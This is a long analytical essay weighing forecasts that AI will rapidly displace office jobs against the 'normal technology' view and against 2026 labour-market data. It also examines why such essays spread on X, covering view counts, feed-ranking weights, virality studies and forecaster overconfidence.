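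Caroline's troubles make it easier to picture a future in which Europe is shut out of advanced AI, but they don't make that future more likely. People tend to overestimate the chance of things they can picture easily. A reader who became more confident in the forecast after reading about Caroline therefore has reason to return to the earlier estimate, unless they can name an argument that justified the change.

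Pearl also gives the best defence of these stories. He says they can "clear away mental fog" when people already talk about an outcome without thinking about what would have to happen first. The Citrini memo is useful in this way even to somebody who thinks it is wrong, because Van Geelen and Shah spell out each step from layoffs to a market crash, so an economist can say which step fails. Pearl's objection doesn't apply to Shumer, Schrittwieser or Aschenbrenner, who made their arguments in ordinary essays.

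### Denying that the tools work

Edward Zitron, who hosts the technology podcast Better Offline, goes much further than Marcus. In *No, Something Big Isn't Coming* (Zitron, 2026), he says that Shumer's description of AI writing software on its own "could not be further from the truth", and that people like Shumer deceive the public to sell AI. Harry Khachatrian, a software engineer quoted by Mediaite, accepted that AI helps in some areas but wrote that "it can't do any of what's described here".

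This claim was already hard to defend in February 2026, when Marcus granted that the tools had improved and engineers elsewhere told Fortune that they had stopped writing code by hand. By December it had become much harder to defend, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Zitron has a stronger argument about OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3 Codex was "instrumental in creating itself". He replies that OpenAI had used its own product to test and debug that product, and that people were still building the models. That is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he says, because software that can help debug the training of a leading AI model is plainly useful.

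On their podcast, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained instead that companies present AGI as inevitable if society supplies enough data and money (Bender and Hanna, 2025). A person can agree with this complaint and still find the current tools very useful.

The technology journalist Casey Newton had tried to answer these critics in December 2024, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He divided AI's critics into those who think it "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He argued that the first group focused on what AI does badly while its developers kept improving the best it can do. He pointed out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users at the time, and that GPT-4 correctly answered all the prompts Marcus had published to show what GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't do. Newton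 cited Scott Alexander's observation that sceptics then tend to find a slightly harder task and say that this one requires true intelligence. If a sceptic does that every time, no result can count against their view.

Marcus answered in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that Newton had attacked a straw man. He had never thought AI was fake, and he expected AGI to come eventually. He doubted that companies could reach it just by giving language models more data and computing power. As for the prompts, he thought the newer models had probably trained on his published examples and would still fail on slight variations. Anyone can test that by writing new variations and keeping them private, so on this point his scepticism is open to evidence. Newton's charge fits the flat denials of February 2026 better. (Zitron's record as a forecaster is another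 matter, which Luu takes up in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*.)

In the same reply, Marcus wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about language models' diminishing returns would be reason to start preparing immediately. Fourteen months later, Shumer defended his essay by saying that people deserved to know about even a 20% chance. They were making the same argument, though Marcus had treaties and regulation in mind and Shumer was thinking of families and their savings.

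### Which objections count against the forecast

AI coding tools work, so Shumer's argument doesn't fail at its first step. Only the objection about errors still makes his forecast less likely. If mistakes in law, medicine or finance stay common and expensive to find, firms will keep people on to look for them, and the disruption will come later or be smaller than he expects. The studies he left out count against his forecast to the extent that they show mistakes staying common and expensive to find.

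Even if Chilson and Frazier are right about fear, and Pearl about fiction, it doesn't follow that anyone's job is safer. Shumer's business interests and the Reflection affair of September 2024 do weaken his own testimony, which is part of the support for his forecast. Anyone persuaded mainly by his story of the four hours away from the computer should now be less sure, but people persuaded by METR's measurements, or by trying the tools on their own work, have no reason to change their minds because of the affair.

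## The case that AI will change society slowly, and the evidence from jobs

Some of the best-known critics of the rapid-change essays expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt that its abilities will soon change how a hospital or an insurance firm works. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

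### From "normal technology" to the "missing quadrant"

"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. It forecasts that AI will transform the economy, but over decades. It distinguishes the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the products companies build with it and from people's decisions to use those products, and it argues that each moves at its own speed. The paper calls this slow transformation its median outcome but gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether it puts the chance of much faster change at 5% or 40%.

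That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to readers who had adopted their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5. They had never said that AI progress would stall, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence either way. This is consistent, but it makes their view hard to disprove. They even called the core of their thesis "almost tautological". When the *AI 2027* team asked them about 2027, they said it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025" and declined to describe 2035 or 2045.

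By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had founded a research nonprofit with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks in its way. Many heads of AI companies score high on power and low on bottlenecks, while people who want to protect existing professions and rules from AI score the reverse. The three researchers put themselves in the corner where both scores are high, which they think has too few people.

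The biggest change since 2025 is the attention Narayanan and Kapoor give to AI that improves itself, which they barely mentioned in the original essay. In the guide they said it would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI's own design, and that researchers were nowhere close to it anyway. But they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did learn to improve itself, and in November 2026 they made measuring progress towards self-improvement the first item on their research agenda. They still doubt that it has arrived. In one of their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents.

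They have also become more impatient with institutions. They now say that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change", and they criticise people who treat existing organisations as fixed. Their 2025 essay gave a timescale of decades, but the four theses that open the 2026 piece give none. Their central claim is still that people and organisations, more than capability, will set the pace of change.

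### The steps between a capable model and a lost job

Even if a new model can review a commercial contract as well as a junior lawyer, several things have to happen before any junior lawyer is out of work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk based on the essay, Narayanan gives reasons why most of them are slow.

Somebody first has to turn the model into a product that a law firm can rely on. Passing the bar exam is little evidence that a model can do legal work, because the exam's questions differ from what lawyers do each day. A model that is right nine times in ten makes an impressive demonstration but may be useless for work in which a mistake in one contract can cost the client a million dollars.

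The firm's lawyers then have to use the product, and access is a poor guide to use. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users turned to one on any given day, according to the guide. Narayanan's slides set a widely quoted figure, that 40% of US adults were using generative AI, beside an estimate that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which is what you get if AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours. (These figures are now old, and use has grown since.)

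Next the firm has to reorganise. If juniors finish contracts in half the time, the firm saves no salaries until it changes how it divides the work, trains people and bills clients. Factories had to make similar changes before they benefited from electricity. Narayanan compares work to a sandwich whose filling shrinks while its bun grows, because people do less of the core task and more checking and supervision. His best example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The profession still projects decades of growth. Narayanan can't find any particular ability that explains this, and suggests a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

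Law and liability also slow adoption, because somebody must answer for a bad contract clause or a missed tumour. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI. But that included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Regulated systems can stay out of date for decades. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

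Even after all this, a manager has to decide to employ fewer people. The political writer Richard Hanania lists eight reasons not to, some of which appear in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They include having people to boss around and having "someone to share blame with if things go wrong". These reasons probably do sway some managers, but a firm that keeps staff for such reasons will eventually face a competitor that doesn't. Firms can also shrink without layoffs by leaving posts empty when people resign. This mostly hurts people who would otherwise have been hired, and they don't appear in any count of layoffs.

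### Could agents skip some of the steps?

The most serious reply is that these steps describe software that helps a worker, whereas an AI agent can do a whole project. An agent can use the programs a firm already has, so nobody needs to build a special product for each task. A manager can brief it much as they would an outside contractor, without learning a new way of working. A new company can use agents from its first day, so it never has to reorganise.

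In an invented example, developing the product takes one year, adoption three, reorganisation five, legal questions two and hiring decisions one, for a total of twelve years. If agents cut the first three steps from nine years to one, the total falls to four. Change can therefore be fast even if some obstacles remain unchanged. In medicine, where the legal step might take eight years instead of two, the total would still be ten years with the same agents.

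Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes how Amodei and others expected AI to affect jobs. Business leaders would see the savings "almost overnight", stop creating new jobs, stop filling empty ones, and then replace workers with agents. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The reply is right, and if both camps expect a slow start, then a slow start is not evidence for either view.

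Narayanan answers that AI has exhausted what it can learn from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the assumptions behind slow timelines, raises the same question of whether AGI can be developed in isolation from the real world. If it can't, agents can't skip adoption, because they need it to become good. This argument looks weaker than it did in 2025, because AI has since made enormous progress in programming and mathematics, where it can practise without customers. Narayanan may still be right about work such as negotiation or nursing, where nobody knows how to give AI that kind of practice.

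If agents do offer a shortcut, it should show up in programming first.

### What Amodei predicted

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years", meaning by some point between May 2026 and May 2030. He gave no probability and did not define an entry-level job.

When Shumer restated the prediction, Amodei's "could" became "will", and the unemployment range, which is the part that anyone can look up, disappeared.

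The two parts of Amodei's prediction also don't fit together very well. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so reaching 10% would take six more points. Even if everyone who lost an entry-level office job stayed unemployed, losing half of those jobs would add six points only if they made up 12% of the labour force. They could conceivably make up that much, but not the 32% needed to bring unemployment to 20%. The top of the range therefore requires AI to destroy many other jobs too, or the layoffs to drag down the rest of the economy, as they do in the Citrini memo.

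Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, traces how Amodei's statements changed during 2026. In January Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that total use of something may rise when it becomes cheaper to use. He said that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10% and becomes about ten times as productive. In June he was gloomier again, and said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

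The May version is much less comforting than it sounds. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds up only if customers want ten times as much. If they want three times as much, seven jobs in ten disappear. Demand for software might grow tenfold, since people seem to want unlimited amounts of it, but demand for tax returns probably won't.

### How many people use AI at work

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US workplaces use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing, while growth in AI use has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. The figure counts every workplace equally, whatever its size, so the share of people who work somewhere that uses AI is probably higher. Trends are hard to read because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025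 to cover AI "in any business function".

Surveys of people give higher figures. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites one in which 46% of US respondents over 18 were using language models at work by mid-2025. That figure doesn't show how often they used them or for how much of their work.

A quarter of workplaces use AI four years after ChatGPT came out, which fits the slow view quite well. But that share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

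Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few AI-heavy industries while their payrolls shrink. This is what we would expect if AI were replacing workers, but firms that hired too many people earlier can also cut staff and raise output per worker without AI. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a finding by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak that employees who use AI work 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. Busy people may be more likely to try AI, so this doesn't show that it makes work slower.

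### Unemployment and layoffs

The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that almost nobody was left to hire, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak".

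People who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the official rate could understate the damage from AI, but not by much. If all the missing million had stayed in the labour force and failed to find jobs, unemployment would be roughly 4.6%, still less than half of Amodei's lower figure.

Layoffs are rare too. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls, and in early November the four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000, the lowest on record. But hiring has weakened. Long describes a "low hire, low fire" economy that is comfortable for people with jobs but miserable for those looking for one.

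Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly one in every 300 layoffs if September was a typical month. The count excludes hiring freezes and jobs that companies leave unfilled. It may also include cuts that had little to do with AI, since chief executives who hired too many people in 2021 would probably rather attribute layoffs to AI than to their own overhiring. Using a model intended to capture the net effect, Goldman estimated that AI was subtracting about 11,000 jobs a month from the affected industries in June. Over a year, that comes to less than 0.1% of the workforce.

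The monthly figures vary too much to draw conclusions from any one of them. In May employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts, about 40% of that month's total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In October they blamed it for 1,265, though AI had not become less capable in between.

People can also lose their jobs because of AI even if it does none of their work. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, the money for them was going to AI. Companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026, and some of them are paying for it partly by cutting staff. Those cuts are not evidence that AI can do what those people did. Some of the money also creates construction jobs, which end when the buildings are finished. Goldman estimates that construction work connected with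 data centres employs 319,000 more people than the industry's normal trend would imply.

### Young workers

If AI is taking jobs anywhere, it should be among young people in occupations whose work AI does best. In the most detailed study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, with workers in less exposed ones. In the November 2025 version, employment of the young workers in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the comparison group, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The falls came mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them.

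The three economists released a revision in August 2026. They found no widespread loss of jobs, but the gap for young workers had widened to 19% (Smith, *No Widespread Displacement*, 2026). The gap was 13% in 2025, according to *斯坦福研究* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a figure that presumably comes from the study's first version in August 2025. The researchers suggest that young employees rely more on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI also has, while older employees know things that people learn only by practice.

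The 19% figure is a relative gap between two groups, so it does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. The gap would be the same if employment in the exposed group fell by 19% while the other group stayed level, or if it fell by 5% while the other group grew by 17%.

Interest rates and over-hiring are the main rival explanations for the fall in young programmers' employment. The Federal Reserve began to raise rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic then stopped. Simply comparing employment before and after 2022 would therefore show a fall whether or not AI contributed. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues control for shocks to each firm, so if high rates make a company cut jobs of every kind by a tenth, the cut doesn't affect their comparison. They also found similar results after leaving out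 technology firms.

These checks make AI a more likely cause, but they don't rule out others. A bank that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 might have cut only junior programmers in 2023, and controlling for shocks to the whole bank would not remove that effect. The best test would be whether the jobs come back when interest rates fall. Nobody can run that test yet. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak November hiring to elevated interest rates and inflation, and Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that many economists still expected the next move in rates to be up.

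Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found more reassuring evidence in the government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when many were entering the job market, had not risen significantly compared with graduates in earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting those who had stopped looking but still wanted a job made the new graduates' rate nearly two points higher, but this broader measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

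The two studies can both be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café is employed, so Fairlie and Wu count no harm, but the payroll data include one fewer young programmer. A Census Bureau working paper from September, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), supports this reading. It compares new graduates by how exposed their majors are to AI. For the most exposed, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The unemployment rate captures very little of this loss, which is substantial for someone starting a career.

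The evidence on wages is harder to interpret. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to decide which occupations were exposed to AI. After 2023, they report, real wage growth in the exposed occupations declined by 6.7%, with no detectable change in employment. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found nearly the opposite, with the adjustment coming through jobs and hardly at all through pay. Age may explain part of the difference, because a figure for a whole occupation can hide a fall in employment among 22-year-olds. But Edlich and Slok also find a decline in wage growth of 24.3% for service workers and none for top earners. Consultants and lawyers use AI a great deal, so it would be strange if AI had reduced wage growth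 that much for service workers and not at all for them. Something other than AI probably affected these results.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no sign across the whole workforce of the rise in unemployment that his chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about. He compared workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. Unemployment among the exposed workers had not risen relative to the others, though hiring of young people into exposed jobs had slowed. McCrory is more believable on this point than Amodei because he publicly contradicted his own company's best-known prediction, even though the company benefits if people think its products are powerful.

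Together, the studies make it likely that AI has already reduced job openings for young people in a few occupations, but nobody has measured the reduction well. They do not support the idea that AI has raised overall unemployment.

### What each side should now worry about

Most of the dated claims about jobs have not come due:

| Who | Claim | When | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The world will look much as it did in 2025 | 2027 | 25.0% of US workplaces use AI |
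| McCrory | AI will not noticeably raise US unemployment | July 2027 | 4.2% in June 2026, 4.0% in November |
| Van Geelen and Shah (scenario only) | US unemployment reaches 10.2% | June 2028 | 4.0% |
| Amodei | AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | 4.0%; a 19% relative gap for the young in exposed occupations |

The early end of Amodei's range has passed without the result he described. For the unemployment half of his prediction to come true by May 2030, the rate would have to rise by about 1.7 points a year from now, starting from an economy with record-low jobless claims. The half about entry-level jobs is closer to coming true. On the Stanford figures, the gap for young workers grew by about six points in a year, and at that pace it would reach 50% in late 2031, about eighteen months after his deadline. This reading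 is very generous to him, because the gap is relative and covers only exposed occupations. But it does show that 4% unemployment, which some people cite to dismiss the whole prediction, doesn't settle the half about entry-level jobs.

The slow view has a different problem, because it makes a claim about decades that no figure from 2026 could refute. The growing gap for young workers should still worry its defenders. They should also watch which industries are affected. In August Goldman's economists thought the drag on hiring was "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but a Goldman memo that circulated in late October described effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. If experienced workers in exposed jobs started to lose them while the economy was growing, that would be strong evidence against the view that institutions set the pace of change.

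The case for slow change may not face its hardest test until a recession. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, found that companies mostly automate during downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed level when the economy grew, dropped in each of several recessions since the early 1980s, and never recovered. If AI follows this pattern, the calm of 2026 is weak evidence of what firms would do in a recession, which Goldman does not expect in 2027.

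Briggs thinks AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, but unemployment would rise by much less than 9 points if the losses were spread over many years. He had earlier spread a similar number, about 15 million people, over a decade. If 0.9% of workers lost their jobs to AI each year and took six months on average to find another, unemployment would be less than half a point higher at any one time. It would reach Amodei's range only if the losses came much faster or the people who lost their jobs stayed out of work for years.

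When a recession comes, people on both sides will be tempted to claim the layoffs as proof, so it would help to agree on a benchmark beforehand. Briggs offers one based on 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, where employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point rise in national unemployment. Losses of about that size in AI-exposed occupations would mean that AI had behaved like earlier automation, but losses several times as large would seriously weaken the case for calling it normal.

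## Why these essays spread and what their reach shows

Shumer's essay had more than 20 million views on X within a day and 65 million after two, as *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* noted at the time. Much of that speed came from how X works and how Shumer writes, which have little to do with whether his forecast is right. Evidence about jobs has come more slowly. Economists needed several years of payroll records to find a gap in the employment of young programmers, and they still disagree about what caused it.

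### X's million-dollar prize

X had begun the year by promoting long articles. On 7 January 2026 it let all Premium subscribers publish them, which only subscribers to its most expensive plan could do before. According to PPC Land (2026), X said on 16 January that it had more than doubled the pool of money it shares with writers and would pay only for views by subscribers in their main feeds. It said it might also give long articles more weight than short posts. It offered $1 million for the top article of the next payout period.

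The Hans India's *X Announces $1 Million Prize for Best Long-Form Article in 2026* (2026) reports that only US users could enter, by posting an original article of at least 1,000 words between 16 and 28 January. X would choose the winner mainly by "Verified Home Timeline impressions", the number of times an article appeared in the main feeds of paying users. The rules excluded anything known to be false but gave no extra credit for accuracy.

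None of the seven prize-winning articles was about AI. The first-place article attacked the consulting firm Deloitte over its government contracts. *X is offering millions of dollars in rewards for good articles* (David, 2026) reports that the Deloitte article's writer had only about 90,000 followers but had built a database from millions of government invoices and checked it against audit reports. Popular articles can therefore contain serious work. The runner-up, a guide to trading on President Trump's tariff threats, won $500,000. (Another report gives $250,000, but only the higher figure fits the total of $2.15 million.) Dan Koe, who writes about self-improvement, received $250,000 for an article on concentration. Four others won $100,000 each, and Social Media Today lists their topics as Greenland, welfare fraud in Minnesota, the end of slavery and extreme weather.

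Shumer posted his essay in the second week of February, after the contest had closed and within a week of X announcing the winners, so it was not an entry. It might not have qualified anyway, because X could disqualify work that AI had substantially helped to write. But David reports that X had also changed its ranking to recommend long articles over short posts, and if that is right, it probably helped Shumer.

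Eighty million views is a lot, but it was not the record for a long article on X, even that winter:

| Article | Subject | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Koe, 12 January | How to fix your life in one day | 170 million |
| Shumer, February | AI and jobs | More than 80 million |
| Contest winner, January | Deloitte's contracts | 45 million |
| Koe's contest entry, January | How to concentrate | 11 million |

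Biteye (2026), in *Data Review of Twitter's Million Dollar Long Article Contest*, says Koe's first article didn't win because it appeared four days before the contest opened. Koe wrote his two articles in the same month for much the same audience, yet one had about 15 times as many views as the other. It is hard to believe that it was 15 times as good. Shumer's 80 million views are no more evidence about jobs than Koe's 170 million are evidence that people can fix their lives in a day.

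### What X counts as a view

X's *About view counts* defines a view as each time a logged-in user sees a post, whether in the feed, in search results or on a profile. Someone who sees a post on a laptop and then on a phone counts twice, and authors add to the total by looking at their own posts. X tells developers that the figure is the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen, so an article can gain views without anyone opening it.

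People often read view counts as numbers of people. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* described 72 million views as "more than a third of the platform's users", which would be true only if no user had seen the post twice.

If each person who came across Shumer's essay on X saw it 2.5 times on average, 80 million views would mean 32 million people. If one in ten of them opened it and a quarter of those reached the end, 3.2 million people would have opened the essay and 800,000 would have finished it. These rates are invented, and the true ones could be much higher or lower. Even 800,000 would be a remarkable readership for 5,000 words about AI, though it is a hundredth of the view count. X's count also leaves out everyone who read the essay in Fortune or in an email.

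### How the feed chooses

X ranks posts by estimating the probability that a user will take each action on a post, multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in the version X published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published new weights that lowered the weight of a reply to 5.

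If X predicts that 10% of users will like a sensible essay about AI, 1% will repost it and 0.5% will reply, the essay scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.0675, or about 0.13. If a second essay annoys people, and X predicts 4% likes, 1% reposts and 2% replies, it scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.27, or 0.30. The second essay scores more than twice as high with fewer than half as many likes. It would still score higher with the lower weight for replies, by 0.13 to about 0.09. By this arithmetic, people who replied to Shumer to call him a salesman probably helped his essay reach more users on X.

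Researchers disagree about what replies mean. Li and Gao treat replies as thoughtful, because writing one takes effort, and likes and reposts as quick reactions. They rebuilt X's ranking system and ran it on posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the system's weights did little to reduce the spread of posts linking to unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the system predicted enough replies and quotations reduced it much more.

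Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give a less flattering picture of replies in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026). They had 715 American users install a browser extension that recorded their feeds in September and October 2024, then compared the posts with each user's stated values. X tended to promote posts that clashed with those values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but were where people engaged most with posts they disagreed with. If many replies are angry, Li and Gao's remedy could keep out some unreliable links while letting through more posts that make people furious. Epstein's study is observational, so it can't rule out other reasons for the pattern.

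Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told critics of the feed that the study was out of date. He said that in July 2026 X had greatly raised the weight of replies to friends' posts, which had cut anger-provoking material by an order of magnitude. That may well be true, but all six essays had come out by then.

The best evidence that the ranking affects what people think comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that randomly assigned American users in 2023 to either X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and shifted towards conservative opinions. Moving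 people the other way had no comparable effect, which suggests that the ranked feed's effect on opinion doesn't wear off quickly. The study measured opinions on matters such as the war in Ukraine, so applying its findings to beliefs about AI is a guess, though a reasonable one.

### How Shumer holds the reader

Shumer addresses the essay to "the people in my life" who don't work in AI. This makes it feel like a private letter, even to strangers, and makes it easy to pass on, since most readers have a parent or friend who fits that description. He then admits that he has been giving those people "the polite, cocktail-party version" because the honest one "sounds like I've lost my mind", which acknowledges that reaction before a skeptical reader can voice it.

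Shumer's paragraphs are short, and the last is three words long. He also gives readers a deadline, saying they have a "brief window" to get ahead of everybody else and that it "won't stay open long". He then asks them to share the essay and flatters them for doing it: "You can be the reason someone you care about gets a head start." Nahman noticed that Shumer begins in the tone of a whistle-blower and, about halfway through, turns to "a full-throated pitch" for using AI.

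These devices are not dishonest, and a writer with a true and urgent warning has good reason to make it gripping. But they would work for almost any warning, so a passage that would be just as gripping with a different forecast doesn't support either one. For example, someone could write to friends and family about the coming collapse of the dollar, admit that he sounds mad, tell them they have six months to buy gold and ask them to pass the message on.

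The Citrini memo relies instead on precision. It gives unemployment in June 2028 as 10.2%, and the decimal point makes the figure look like a measurement.

### What people pass on

In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman tested which emotions lead people to share articles. They collected nearly 7,000 articles that the New York Times published over three months in 2008, and recorded which ones reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. An article that was angrier than average by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, was 34% more likely to make the list. The same increase in awe raised the likelihood by 30% and in anxiety by 21%, while the same increase in sadness lowered it by 16%. Useful articles were also more likely to make the list. Berger and Milkman think the emotions differ in their effect because anger, awe and anxiety arouse people,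 while sadness makes them passive.

Shumer's essay fits these results closely. It inspires awe by describing an app that builds and tests itself while he is out, and it raises anxiety about the reader's job before giving several pages of advice. The same forecast would probably have spread less if it had only mourned the end of office work and left readers with nothing to do about it. The study is a limited guide to X because it measured people choosing to email a story in 2008, with no ranking system affecting who saw it. It also found that positive articles were shared more than negative ones on average, which complicates the idea that fear is what makes writing spread and fits Koe's success fairly well.

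### Confidence and lucky calls

Nahman complains that traditional publishers used to ask who an author was and what he stood to gain before publishing his ideas. Fortune printed Shumer's essay within days, so editors were not much of a barrier in this case, and older evidence suggests they never were.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over roughly two decades. Experts who explained everything by one big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on many. The experts whom the media consulted most were also more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock thought this suited everyone, because journalists want a clear answer, confident experts supply one, and the audience rarely goes back to check. His results are averages, so they don't show that any particular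 confident person is wrong, but they do mean that the repeated "I know" at the end of Shumer's essay shouldn't make readers more confident.

A famous correct forecast is weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than it seems. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied the forecasts that about 50 economists gave the Wall Street Journal every six months between 2002 and 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. The economist who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes had the worst record overall.

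If a crash happens in two years out of twenty, a forecaster who predicts one every year gets both crashes right but is wrong eighteen times, while one who never predicts a crash is wrong only twice. Anybody who looks only at the two crashes will think the first forecaster is exceptionally good. So when an essayist points to an early and correct prediction about AI, readers need to see the rest of his predictions to judge his accuracy. The same is true of a sceptic who is still known for predicting the dot-com crash. But if missing a crash does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, the gloomy forecaster may be more useful, as long as nobody assumes he is also more accurate.

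### One estimate out of a hundred

Readers can get a badly distorted picture even if every writer is honest and well informed. Suppose that AI will eliminate 10% of office jobs by some date, and that 100 equally informed people each estimate the figure. Their errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The average of their estimates would probably be within half a point of the truth, but the highest would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 10 points, too high. If only that estimate circulates, the public hears that AI will eliminate 20% of office jobs, twice the true figure.

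The distortion grows as more people write forecasts. The highest of ten estimates would be about 16%, and the highest of a thousand about 23%. X increased the number of potential forecasters when it opened long articles to all its subscribers.

The same filter favors the lowest of the 100 estimates, which would be about zero, because "AI will take nobody's job" is also a good headline. Someone who saw both extremes and averaged them would be fairly accurate in this example, but many people's feeds show mostly one side. The estimates of 9% or 11% are the most worth reading about, but they come from the least exciting essays.

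This example is simpler than real forecasting. Feeds also reward good writing, and some measured pieces find readers, as Narayanan and Kapoor's did. Real forecasters' errors aren't independent either, since many forecasters read one another. If most of them are wrong in the same direction, the average will be wrong too, and the boldest forecast may be closest to the truth. The example gives a reason to distrust an estimate that became famous for being striking, but we can't use it to find the right estimate.

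### The fall in share prices

Citrini Research published its memo on Sunday 22 February 2026. The next day the Dow Jones index fell 1.7% and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.0%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Software shares lost 3.82%, which Fortune (2026) attributed largely to fear caused by the memo. Many companies named in the memo did worse. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

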